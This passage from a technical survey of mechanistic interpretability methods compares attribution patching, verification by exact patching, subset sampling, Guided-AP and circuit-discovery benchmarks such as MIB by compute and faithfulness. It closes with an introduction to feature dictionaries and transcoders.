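| Measuring neurons after the activation function | none | the neuron's own nonlinearity | Pythia-12B |
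| Query-key fix | less than 2 forward | saturated attention, for queries and keys only | Pythia-12B |
| GradDrop | L backward, or (L + 1)/2 with reuse | cancelling effects | Pythia-12B |
| Relevance patching | none | unreliable gradients, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream | Qwen2-7B |
| GIM | none | attention self-repair and other interactions | Gemma-2-9B |
| EAP-IG, S points | about S − 1 forward and S − 1 backward | curvature when all components move together | Gemma-2-2B |
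| Integrated gradients for each component | S forward and S backward per component | curvature for an isolated patch | Gemma-2-2B |
| One-step Hessian correction, all together | 1 backward | curvature, mixed with interactions | unclear from the timings |
| One-step Hessian correction, separately | at least 1 backward per component | curvature for an isolated patch | Gemma-2-9B, if run separately |
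| Exact patching | 1 forward per component | all approximation error | Pythia-12B |

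## Screening with estimates and verifying with exact patches

Correcting the estimate for a single component usually takes at least as much compute as patching that component exactly. A quick estimate is therefore most useful for deciding which components to patch. Kramár and colleagues recommend running attribution patching first and sorting all components by the absolute value of their estimates. In the second stage, which they call verification, the researcher patches the components exactly, one at a time from the top of the list, and replaces each estimate with the measured effect.

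A false positive, a component with a large estimate but a small true effect, wastes only one forward pass, because the exact patch shows that it doesn't matter. A false negative, which has a large true effect but a small estimate, is much worse. A researcher who works down the ranked list and stops after 500 patches never reaches it, and can't tell from those 500 results that it was missed. Patching every component would find it, but screening is meant to avoid that computation.

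Screening only requires the estimates to rank components correctly. When Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for edges, the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. Doubling every estimate would not change the ranking, but the wide scatter around the line is a bigger problem because it puts components in the wrong order.

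### The cost of verified recall

Kramár and colleagues compare methods by counting the forward passes needed to verify the K components with the largest true effects, including the passes spent on estimates. With a perfect ranking, the total would be K. Calculating the total requires the exact effect of every component, so it is useful for testing methods, but a researcher can't calculate it during an ordinary study.

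The number of passes needed to find the K largest components depends on how far down the estimated list the lowest-ranked of them is. Suppose the estimates take the equivalent of 4 passes and the three largest components are 1st, 2nd and 40th in the list. Finding the largest takes 5 passes in total and finding the top two takes 6, but finding all three takes 44.

Because one bad miss can dominate this measure, Kramár and colleagues also report the compute needed to find 90% of the top K. They summarise each method by the geometric mean of its compute over all values of K, weighted by 1/K and expressed relative to a perfect ranking. This weighting gives values of K from 1 to 10 about as much influence as values from 10 to 100.

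The simplest alternative to attribution patching is to patch components in random order. Finding the top K of N components this way takes K × (N + 1) / (K + 1) patches on average. For the ten most important of 14,336 neurons in a layer, that is about 13,000 patches, or 91% of a full sweep.

### Patching many components at once

Subset sampling needs no gradients. It patches random groups of components and works out each component's effect from the results:

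1. Choose a prompt pair at random, and put each component in the subset with a small probability p, such as 0.01 or 0.03.
2. Patch the whole subset in one forward pass and record the change in the metric.
3. Repeat with new random subsets.
4. For each component, take the average effect of the subsets that contained it and subtract the average effect of those that didn't.

In an invented example, components A, B and C have effects of 2, 0.5 and 0. Patching none of them leaves the metric unchanged, patching A and B changes it by 2.5, A and C by 2, and B and C by 0.5. The runs that patch A average 2.25 and the other two average 0.25, so the estimate for A is 2. The same four runs give 0.5 for B and 0 for C. This saves no runs with three components, but the same method can estimate the effects of hundreds of thousands of components from a few thousand runs. With random subsets, the other components'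 effects cancel only on average, which leaves some noise in each estimate.

The method assumes that patching a group changes the metric by the sum of the individual effects. Kramár and colleagues show that when pairs of components interact, the estimate for a component is off by p times the sum of its interactions. If a component has an effect of 0.5 and interactions that sum to −20, the expected estimate is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 with p = 0.03, and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 with p = 0.01.

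If effects do add, the standard error of an estimate after m runs is approximately

√( sum of the squares of the other components' effects / m )

The probability p cancels out of this formula because larger subsets include each component in more runs but also add noise from the other components. Since p affects the bias but not the overall noise, small values should work better, and Kramár and colleagues found that values above 0.03 consistently performed worse.

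Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea with a different calculation in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They set random groups of attention heads to zero, measured accuracy on tasks such as school mathematics and coding, and fitted a Lasso regression, which explains the results with as few important heads as possible. Besides additivity, this assumes that only a few heads matter. In theory, the number of runs then grows with k × log(N/k) instead of N, where k is the number of important heads.

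Bair and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of a greedy search, using up to 50 times fewer evaluations, on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A full greedy search sweeps all the heads again for each one it selects, so the saving over a single sweep may be smaller. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a paper on communication between language models, ranks 1,152 heads using 200 random masks, each removing about 5% of the heads. It assumes that the heads' effects add up because this is convenient for ranking, and doesn't claim that heads act independently. Both studies measure accuracy, which attribution patching can't use as a metric.

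Block patching divides the components into fixed groups and patches each group once. The researcher then individually patches the members of the groups with the largest effects. Larger blocks take fewer passes to screen but more to search. Hierarchical grouping avoids this trade-off by repeatedly dividing each promising block into smaller ones. If only one component among N had any effect, splitting into three at each level would find it in about 3 × log₃(N) passes, or roughly 60 for the 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs in the Chinchilla example. Real models are much harder to search this way, because thousands of small effects add up within a block, and positive and negative effects can cancel.

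### The comparison on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods in 2024 on four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They looked separately at MLP neurons and at the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, counting each token position as a separate component. The prompts were of three kinds:

- Two carefully matched pairs, one an indirect-object sentence and the other a factual prompt that asks for the country of Barcelona, with Beijing and China in the corrupted version.
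- A pair of unrelated text fragments, to see whether attribution patching depends on a clean contrast.
- Two larger sets, with 120 indirect-object pairs and 100 pairs in which the model chooses between "a" and "an".

Attribution patching found the most important components in fewer passes than subset sampling, blocks, hierarchical grouping or random order, and AtP*, which adds the query-key fix and GradDrop, did better still. The grouping methods still beat patching in random order. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated fragments, so its success doesn't seem to require a carefully designed prompt pair. Results with the looser 90% target showed that a small minority of components caused AtP*'s remaining misses.

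The comparison favored the grouping methods, because Kramár and colleagues tried several block sizes, tree depths and sampling probabilities and kept the setting that needed the least compute. A researcher who doesn't know the exact effects couldn't choose the best setting this way. Attribution patching has no such settings and still did better. However, they reported the results as curves, without summary ratios in the text, and tested only one family of models.

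Subset sampling has an advantage over blocks on the larger prompt sets because each subset can use a different prompt pair, so the same runs average over both components and prompts. Blocks and hierarchical grouping have to repeat their search for every pair. Patching in random order also improves with many pairs, because the researcher can patch each component on one pair first and then focus on those with the largest effects so far.

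### Bounding the effect of a missed component

Subset sampling ranks components less efficiently than attribution patching, but it doesn't use gradients and so doesn't share the same blind spots. Kramár and colleagues use it to limit how large an effect the screening could have missed:

1. Set aside the components with the largest estimates, for example the top 1,024.
2. Run subset sampling and record the two averages and their spread for every remaining component.
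3. Choose a threshold θ. For each remaining component, test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ, using t = (θ − |difference between the averages|) / standard error.
4. Take the largest p-value among all these tests. If even that one is below 0.01, conclude with 99% confidence that no remaining component has an effect of θ or more.
5. Find the smallest θ that passes.

The largest p-value needs none of the usual correction for testing many components, because the hypothesis to reject is that at least one component has a large effect. Rejecting it requires a significant result for every component.

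In one of their examples, which used a single prompt pair, the bound located the largest real false negative fairly early. In another, which used many pairs and had no large false negative, the bound kept falling as they added samples. With many pairs, calculating the bound also took far less compute than verifying 1,024 components on each pair.

The guarantee requires effects to be roughly additive and averages to follow a bell curve. Strong interactions could hide a component from subset sampling as well. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the measurements instead of assuming a bell curve, may be more reliable but takes more compute.

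### Guided-AP: using exact patches to correct the rest

Verification normally improves only the estimates it replaces. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, also uses exact patches to correct components that nobody has measured. It relies on the observation that, on a given prompt, many estimates are wrong in the same direction. With a budget of 256 exact patches for one layer, it works as follows:

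1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in the layer with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and choose eight at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons exactly and subtract each estimate from the measured effect to get its error.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the largest estimates outside this sample.
5. Keep the 256 measured effects, and add the median of the 64 errors to every other estimate.

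The median is the shift that minimizes the total absolute error on the sample, and a few extreme errors barely change it. The sample also has to represent the whole layer. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates, the result was worse than with no shift in eight of nine tests.

They compared Guided-AP with verification alone, given the same running time, on three layers from each of three models. The tasks were indirect-object sentences, factual completion and subject-verb agreement. The relative error in the table is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute exact effects. The last column shows how long verification alone took to reduce that error to 1%.

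| Model and task | Prompt groups | Reduction in mean absolute error | Relative error left | Guided-AP, seconds per layer | Verification alone to 1%, seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, indirect object | 100 | 17% | 0.94% | 2.08 | 16.37 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 100 | 26% | 1.20% | 1.30 | 21.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B, agreement | 100 | 20% | 0.71% | 1.25 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-14B, indirect object | 52 | 24% | 1.34% | 2.95 | 73.12 |
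| Qwen3-14B, factual | 56 | 12% | 0.57% | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-14B, agreement | 53 | 11% | 0.58% | 1.64 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B, indirect object | 10 | 17% | 1.09% | 6.52 | 126.55 |
| Qwen3-32B, factual | 31 | 18% | 1.09% | 3.54 | 67.22 |
| Qwen3-32B, agreement | 40 | 14% | 0.66% | 3.55 | 1.16 |

Guided-AP lowered the error by 11% to 26% at equal running time, but whether it saves time depends on the accuracy required. On Gemma's indirect-object task, it reached the 1% target 7.9 times faster than verification alone. It missed that target on Gemma's factual task and in three of the Qwen3 tests. In the other four tests it met the target, but verification alone met it sooner, with 32 exact patches or fewer. For a 2% target, verification alone was faster in all nine tests, and in seven of them the plain estimates were already accurate enough. Guided-AP did not reach 0.5% in any test.

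Zhang and colleagues also calculated that verification would take 5.9 to 14.7 times as long as Guided-AP to match the error Guided-AP achieved on Qwen3-32B. This comparison is more favourable to Guided-AP because they set the target error after seeing its result. The ratio for subject-verb agreement fell from 5.9 to 2.6 when they recalculated the exact effects with a higher-precision final step.

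Guided-AP still compares well with methods that use more derivatives. On 30 groups of indirect-object prompts with Gemma, it left an error of 0.95% after 2.7 seconds per layer, while Hessian-based corrections left about 1.3% after 19 to 169 seconds. Integrated gradients with eight points also left 1.3%, and took 147 seconds to correct only 256 neurons, longer than the 125 seconds needed to patch all 14,336 exactly. Zhang and Wang's Hessian-based flagging reduced the median error by 10% to 30% in their own tests, but the flags don't give the exact effects.

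The correction does little to reduce false negatives. It adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, so it can't identify a neuron whose effect is much larger than its estimate. The random sample could include such a neuron, but it covers only 64 of 14,336 neurons, or 0.4%. Both Guided-AP and verification alone found nearly all of the ten largest effects in the Gemma tests, so the benefit of Guided-AP is a better estimate of the many smaller effects.

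### Corrections learned from earlier prompts

Errors in estimating a component's effect can also recur across prompts. In a second version of Guided-AP, Zhang and colleagues measured 1,600 exact effects on 50 groups of calibration prompts and used the estimates' errors to choose which attention heads to verify on later prompts. They tested this on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 16 to 128 exact patches per prompt.

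The results were mixed even with the calibration compute spread over a projected 10,000 prompts. With 16 patches per prompt, the learned choice reduced the error on the indirect-object task by 12% in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5. On factual completion, it increased the error by 20% in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Qwen2.5. The largest estimates on that task already had the largest errors, so there was little room for a learned choice to improve on patching the largest estimates.

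For shorter studies, verifying more components was a better use of compute than the learned methods. It did better in every comparison at 100 prompts. At 1,000 prompts it did significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons, and the learned methods did significantly better in none. Where learning did help at the smallest budget, it was projected to break even at 1,900 to 24,000 prompts, a range that includes a variant that learns from curvature instead of exact patches.

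Learned corrections worked better for a head's average effect over a whole dataset. Adding the head's average calibration error to its average estimate reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion, without any exact patches on the new prompts. Where corrections helped, the projected break-even point was about 500 to 2,700 prompts. But on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5, the correction increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues link this to biased sampling, because they had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors on those prompts weren't representative of its errors on other prompts.

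### Dividing a budget of 1,000 forward passes

Suppose a researcher has compute for 1,000 forward passes of Llama 3 8B on short prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured 9 milliseconds per batched patch in Qwen3-8B, and at that speed the passes would take about nine seconds on one processor. The best way to divide the passes depends on the size of the components and the number of prompt pairs. The table gives one reasonable division for each case, with every component patched at all positions at once.

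| What the researcher is studying | Estimates | Exact patches | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, one pair | 4 | 996 of the 1,024 heads | none |
| Neurons, one pair | 37, including GradDrop | 563 of 458,752 neurons | 400 |
| Neurons, 10,000 pairs, 1,000 passes in total | 400, on a sample of 100 pairs | 600, for 20 neurons on 30 pairs each | none |
| Neurons, 10,000 pairs, 1,000 passes for each pair | 40,000, on every pair | 4 million, for 10,000 neurons on 400 pairs each | 1 million |

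Screening is barely necessary for heads on one pair. An exhaustive sweep takes 1,026 passes, and restarting each run from the patched layer brings it well within the budget. Screening matters more for neurons, because 563 exact patches cover only 0.1% of them and evidence about the rest has to come from the random subsets.

The strength of the evidence from 400 subsets depends on the remaining effects. If each of the 458,000 unpatched neurons had an effect of about 0.001 and the effects were additive, the standard error of each neuron's estimated effect would be 0.034. The largest of these estimates would be nearly 5 standard errors from zero by chance alone, and 99% confidence requires another 2.3, so the researcher could rule out a missed neuron only if its effect were above roughly 0.24. This bound is optimistic because with p = 0.03 each neuron appears in only about 12 subsets, too few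 to assume that the estimates are normally distributed. Halving the bound takes four times as many subsets.

A researcher who only wants promising candidates can skip the subsets and verify more neurons instead. *Active Hypothesis Testing under Computational Budgets* (2025), a general statistics paper, proposes choosing exact tests at random, with a higher chance for promising cases, while keeping the total within a fixed budget. Applied to patching, this method would use some exact patches on lower-ranked neurons.

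With 10,000 pairs and the same limit of 1,000 passes, the researcher cannot run even the estimates on every pair and has to work from a sample. If the standard deviation of a neuron's effect across pairs is about equal to its mean, measuring the effect on 30 pairs gives a standard error of 18% of the mean. Measuring it on 400 pairs reduces the error to 5%, so there is rarely a reason to verify a neuron on all 10,000.

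That is why the last row of the table uses only about half of its 10 million passes. It has 2,500 times as many random subsets as the single-pair case, which would make the bound 50 times tighter if differences between prompts added no noise. The researcher could use some of the remaining passes to learn corrections from earlier prompts. At 10,000 prompts, a correction to average effects would be past its projected break-even point, but a learned choice of what to verify might not be. Both made some results worse, so the researcher would first need to check either one against exact patches on separate prompts.

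Averages over many prompts can also hide components that matter only occasionally. Kramár and colleagues found a few that responded to one specific name or object, so their effect was large on some prompt pairs but small on average. If such components matter to the study, the researcher should also look at the largest estimates on individual pairs before choosing which neurons to verify.

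## Whether cheap rankings recover the right circuit

Verification makes the measured effects of individual components accurate, but a researcher can measure every effect exactly and still assemble a circuit that fails.

### How exact effects can give a wrong circuit

Suppose that the metric depends on three components, each equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

L = 3(a + b − ab) + 0.5c

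A and B back each other up, because either one alone contributes 3, and so do both together. The full model scores 3.5, and the fully corrupted model scores 0.

Copying corrupted values into the clean run, one component at a time, gives an effect of 0 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C. Keeping only the components with an effect leaves a circuit of C alone, which recovers 0.5 of 3.5, or 14% of the behaviour. Copying clean values into the corrupted run gives 3 for A, 3 for B and 0.5 for C. The top two are A and B, which together recover 86%, although A and C would recover everything. All six measurements are exact, so more verification would not help.

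EAP-IG moves all components together and averages the gradients, which gives scores of −1.5 for A, −1.5 for B and −0.5 for C. The scores for A and B don't match the exact patching effect in either direction, but they show that the pair matters, which exact patching of the clean run did not show.

The same thing happens in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report exact effects of 0.74 for the backup name-copying heads and only 0.14 for the primary heads, which normally copy the name. Corrupting a primary head activates its backups, which offset most of the loss.

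A quick test of the assembled circuit would expose the failure in the three-component example.

### Agreement with circuits found by hand

Early comparisons treated circuits that researchers had worked out manually as the correct answer. Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching (EAP) with ACDC on the indirect-object task, the later-year task and Python documentation. Measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), EAP identified the known circuit's edges best on two of the three tasks and had the highest average. ACDC with the KL divergence did better on the third task. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the known circuit had estimated effects larger than 0.25 in absolute value.

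This was surprising, because ACDC uses the exact patches that EAP only approximates. But running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the results for Python documentation, and Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP first and then ACDC.

Agreement with a manual circuit is weak evidence, however. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which introduced EAP-IG, compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Both EAP and EAP-IG circuits shared most of their nodes with circuits from earlier causal studies, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. The smallest EAP circuit to include 90% of the nodes in the manual indirect-object circuit had 0% faithfulness. EAP-IG did not consistently estimate individual effects more accurately than EAP, even though its circuits were more faithful.

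The manual circuits are also imperfect. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to published circuits and found two that could lose 20% of their edges with little effect on how well they approximated the model. Scoring a search against a manual circuit penalizes it for correctly leaving out such edges, or for finding a real head that the researchers overlooked. Exact patching is also an unreliable reference when components back each other up. Measuring faithfulness doesn't require a reference circuit, but it doesn't show that a circuit is complete, since A and C in the three-component example are perfectly faithful without B.

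### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, tests methods on faithfulness instead of agreement with a circuit found by hand. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its tests and reports the results of a competition based on it. For circuits, MIB uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect-object sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. MIB includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% right.

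Each method supplies nine circuits, which keep between 0.1% and 50% of the graph. The benchmark corrupts everything outside each one and calculates

faithfulness = (circuit − fully corrupted model) / (full model − fully corrupted model)

where each term is a logit difference. It summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, usually because they leave out components that work against it.

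The table shows the three combinations with results for exact patching of every edge. Random circuits have a CMD of 0.72 to 0.75 on these combinations.

| Method: CPR / CMD | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / – | 1.21 / – | 0.85 / – |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
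| Average of EAP and two EAP-IG versions | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| The same plus Edge Pruning | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| EAP-IG with unstable edges removed | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |

EAP-IG found better circuits than exact patching on both Qwen tasks, with a tiny fraction of the compute. The comparison covers only three combinations of model and task, across two small models, but the results fit the argument that measuring each edge's effect exactly doesn't guarantee a good circuit.

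Whether EAP-IG improves on plain EAP depends on the measure. EAP-IG had a higher CPR in all 11 combinations of model and task. On CMD, it was better in four, worse in three and tied in four. For Llama-3.1 8B on the harder science questions, plain EAP did better, with a CMD of 0.18 compared with 0.22 and 0.37 for the two versions of EAP-IG.

The best scores on the two measures can't come from the same circuits. If a set of circuits averages 2.43 times the full model's logit difference, its average distance from the full model is at least 1.43, far above the best score of 0.03. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to look for components that support the right answer or for a circuit that reproduces the model, including its mistakes.

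Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit part of the competition. One team averaged the scores of several methods and started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores. Another repeatedly resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores changed sign. The third scored whole paths from input to output. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. They did not compare running times, and they warn that missing results don't necessarily mean a method needs too much compute, since teams may have run out of time or memory.

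The omission matters because the entries differ greatly in how much compute they need. Averaging EAP with two versions of EAP-IG adds only a few dozen passes per prompt, while Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small takes the equivalent of about half a million passes in total. Discarding unstable edges needs no extra passes if the program has stored each prompt's scores.

### Circuits that change with the data and the settings

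Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is a statistical estimate and should come with a measure of uncertainty. They measured exact edge effects for individual prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, while for EAP scores it was often larger than the mean. By their count, exact scoring takes two forward passes per edge, or about 65,000 per prompt, so they didn't attempt it on larger models.

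Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of each dataset, with replacement, and used each one to search for a circuit. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks. The average Jaccard index between circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 edges with that index share about 72 edges. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which would mean about 89 shared edges.

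Changing the settings had an even larger effect. On the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuit found by one variant of EAP-IG had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the median circuit of the seven set-ups compared.

Many of these circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour poorly. In that model, the circuits for the indirect-object task had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and those for subject-verb agreement did so on at least 73%. Instability among such small, unfaithful circuits is weak evidence about larger ones that do reproduce the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that their index counts all edges equally, so the measured instability could come from weak edges near the cut-off while a core of edges stays the same.

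Variation between prompts may also come from the model rather than the method. Sun compared how Gemma-2-2B adds numbers of different lengths and found that the important edges differed, for example, between problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. If a model handles such problems differently, the circuit for "addition" depends on the mix of problems in the dataset.

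*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small while varying reasonable choices such as the metric, the type of corruption and the prompts. The discovered circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The searches therefore find real structure in the model, but which circuits they return still depends heavily on these choices. The paper makes no claim about larger models.

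A stability check does not have to take much compute. EAP and EAP-IG average scores over prompts, so researchers can store each prompt's scores and resample them without running the model again. For 1,000 prompts at four bytes per score, the stored scores take up 130 megabytes for GPT-2 small's edges and 6.4 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B's. Testing the faithfulness of each resampled circuit still requires new forward passes, and ACDC and Edge Pruning have to repeat the whole search for each resample.

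### Circuits that serve every task

A stable and faithful circuit may still reveal little about a task if the same circuit turns up for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP) on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits.

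When the components were attention heads and whole MLPs, the task circuit covered a median of 89% of each prompt's circuit with EAP-IG and 78% with RelP. The circuits were consistent across prompts but not specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, setting a task's own circuit to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than setting another task's circuit to zero. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

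The result was the opposite for individual neurons. Removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's neurons, but the task circuit covered only about 4% of each prompt's circuit.

The two methods also found different circuits for the same task. The average Jaccard index between their circuits was 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Either at least one of the methods describes the mechanism poorly, or each finds a different part of it.

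The choice of components probably explains some of the lack of specificity. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, including 26 MLPs, so the top 10% is 23 components. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Removing most of a model's MLPs would disrupt almost any task. Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, but that doesn't solve this problem.

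Neurons are better for finding what is particular to a task, but their scores are much harder to verify. RelP takes the equivalent of about 4,000 forward passes for 1,000 prompts, whether it scores heads or neurons. Exact patching of every neuron on those prompts would take between 229 million and 350 million forward passes.

### Scoring components in groups

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a search that takes backups into account. Their method, JuntaLearner, gives each attention head an adjustable score and trains the scores as follows:

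1. Draw several random sets of heads, favouring those with high scores.
2. Corrupt each whole set on a batch of prompt pairs and measure the drop in the metric.
3. Use a backward pass to raise the scores of heads that contributed to large drops.
4. Repeat with smaller sets as training continues, to separate the important heads from the others.

If a set contains both A and B from the earlier example, the metric falls by 3 and both get credit. The method can also hold some later heads at their clean values, so that they can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, averaging over such interventions gave the primary name-copying heads a score of 1.16 and the backups 0.60, whereas exact patching had ranked the backups higher.

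The tests covered five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured faithfulness, removal effect and specificity. The removal effect is how much task performance drops when the circuit itself is corrupted. Specificity is the removal effect minus the average damage to other tasks. The table gives averages over circuit sizes, weighted toward small circuits. "Signed" rankings put heads that support the right answer first, while the others rank heads by the size of their effect, regardless of direction.

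| Method | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

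With one setting per model, JuntaLearner did only slightly better than signed exact patching, which ignores interactions. Keeping the sign made a much larger difference and required no extra compute. Signed EAP did at least as well as unsigned exact patching on all three measures. EAP-IG scored higher than plain EAP on MIB's CPR but lower on specificity here, because many of its top heads were the same across tasks.

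Holding later heads at their clean values lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, even though the main example of why it should help comes from GPT-2 small. In Qwen3 it improved specificity but lowered the other two. Training on large sets first helped in all three models, which is better evidence that interactions matter.

On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching of every head. On the two smaller models, training took two to eight times as long as exact patching. These times exclude the search for good settings, which takes many training runs.

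Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared JuntaLearner with another learned ranking, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), on MIB's public test data. Which method did better again depended on the summary metric. JuntaLearner's circuits were much closer to the full model on CMD, while MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly from circuits that overshot the full model.

### Comparisons at equal compute

None of these comparisons measures circuit quality at equal compute. MIB and the shared task leave out running time, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues time JuntaLearner only against exact patching. If running time is proportional to the number of passes, EAP would score all the heads of Llama-3.1-8B in about 23 seconds on the task where exact patching took 97 minutes. By that estimate, JuntaLearner needs about 40 times as much compute as signed EAP to outperform it, before any tuning.

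Bhaskar and colleagues come closest to testing whether rankings that take little compute recover the right circuit. They compare ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, and report both running time and KL divergence for circuits of equal sparsity.

A fair test would also let the faster method use more prompts. EAP-IG with ten points could score edges on more than 1,000 prompt pairs with the compute that one exact sweep of GPT-2 small's edges uses on a single pair. Exact effects vary by about half their mean from prompt to prompt, so a single exact sweep may represent the task worse than biased estimates averaged over 1,000 prompts. But more prompts reduce only the sampling noise, not the bias, and in Bhaskar and colleagues' test, EAP's circuits were no more faithful with 100,000 examples than with 200.

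## What feature dictionaries cost to train

The methods so far measure components that a model already has, and a component with a large effect can still be hard to interpret. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train feature dictionaries, which represent activations using a few active features from a very large set. Training a dictionary can take thousands of GPU-hours before researchers can use it to study prompts.

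### What each kind of dictionary reproduces

A dictionary has an encoder, which computes the features f from an activation x, and a decoder, which turns the features back into a vector:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

output = W_dec · f + b_dec

The function σ sets most features to zero. Two common choices are JumpReLU, which zeroes every feature below a learned threshold, and TopK, which keeps only the k largest. The main kinds of dictionary differ in their input x and in what their output is trained to match.

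| Dictionary | Takes in | Reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | an activation at one place in the model | the same activation |
| Transcoder | the input to one layer's MLP | that MLP's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the MLP inputs of all layers, one layer per feature | the MLP outputs of all layers, with each feature contributing to its own layer and every later one |

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation, while a transcoder approximates the MLP's computation. If a researcher replaces the MLPs with transcoders and holds the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is linear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses this property to build attribution graphs.

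They chose the cross-layer version because the same concept often reappears in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can omit steps that the model takes.

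Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest versions averaged 88 and 235 active features per token, respectively. On a 14-token prompt, the 18-layer model's 10 million features make 140 million feature-position pairs, of which about 1,200 are active. Patching a feature that is inactive on both prompts changes nothing, so about 2,500 exact patches would cover a prompt pair. Even GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, has 516,000 neuron-position pairs at that length. Dictionaries therefore make the work on each prompt manageable, and most of the compute goes into training them.

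### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the first methods for running attribution patching over learned features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each of Pythia-70M's six layers, which made 18 dictionaries. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, 64 times the model's width of 512. Together they have about 600 million parameters, more than eight times as many as the model.

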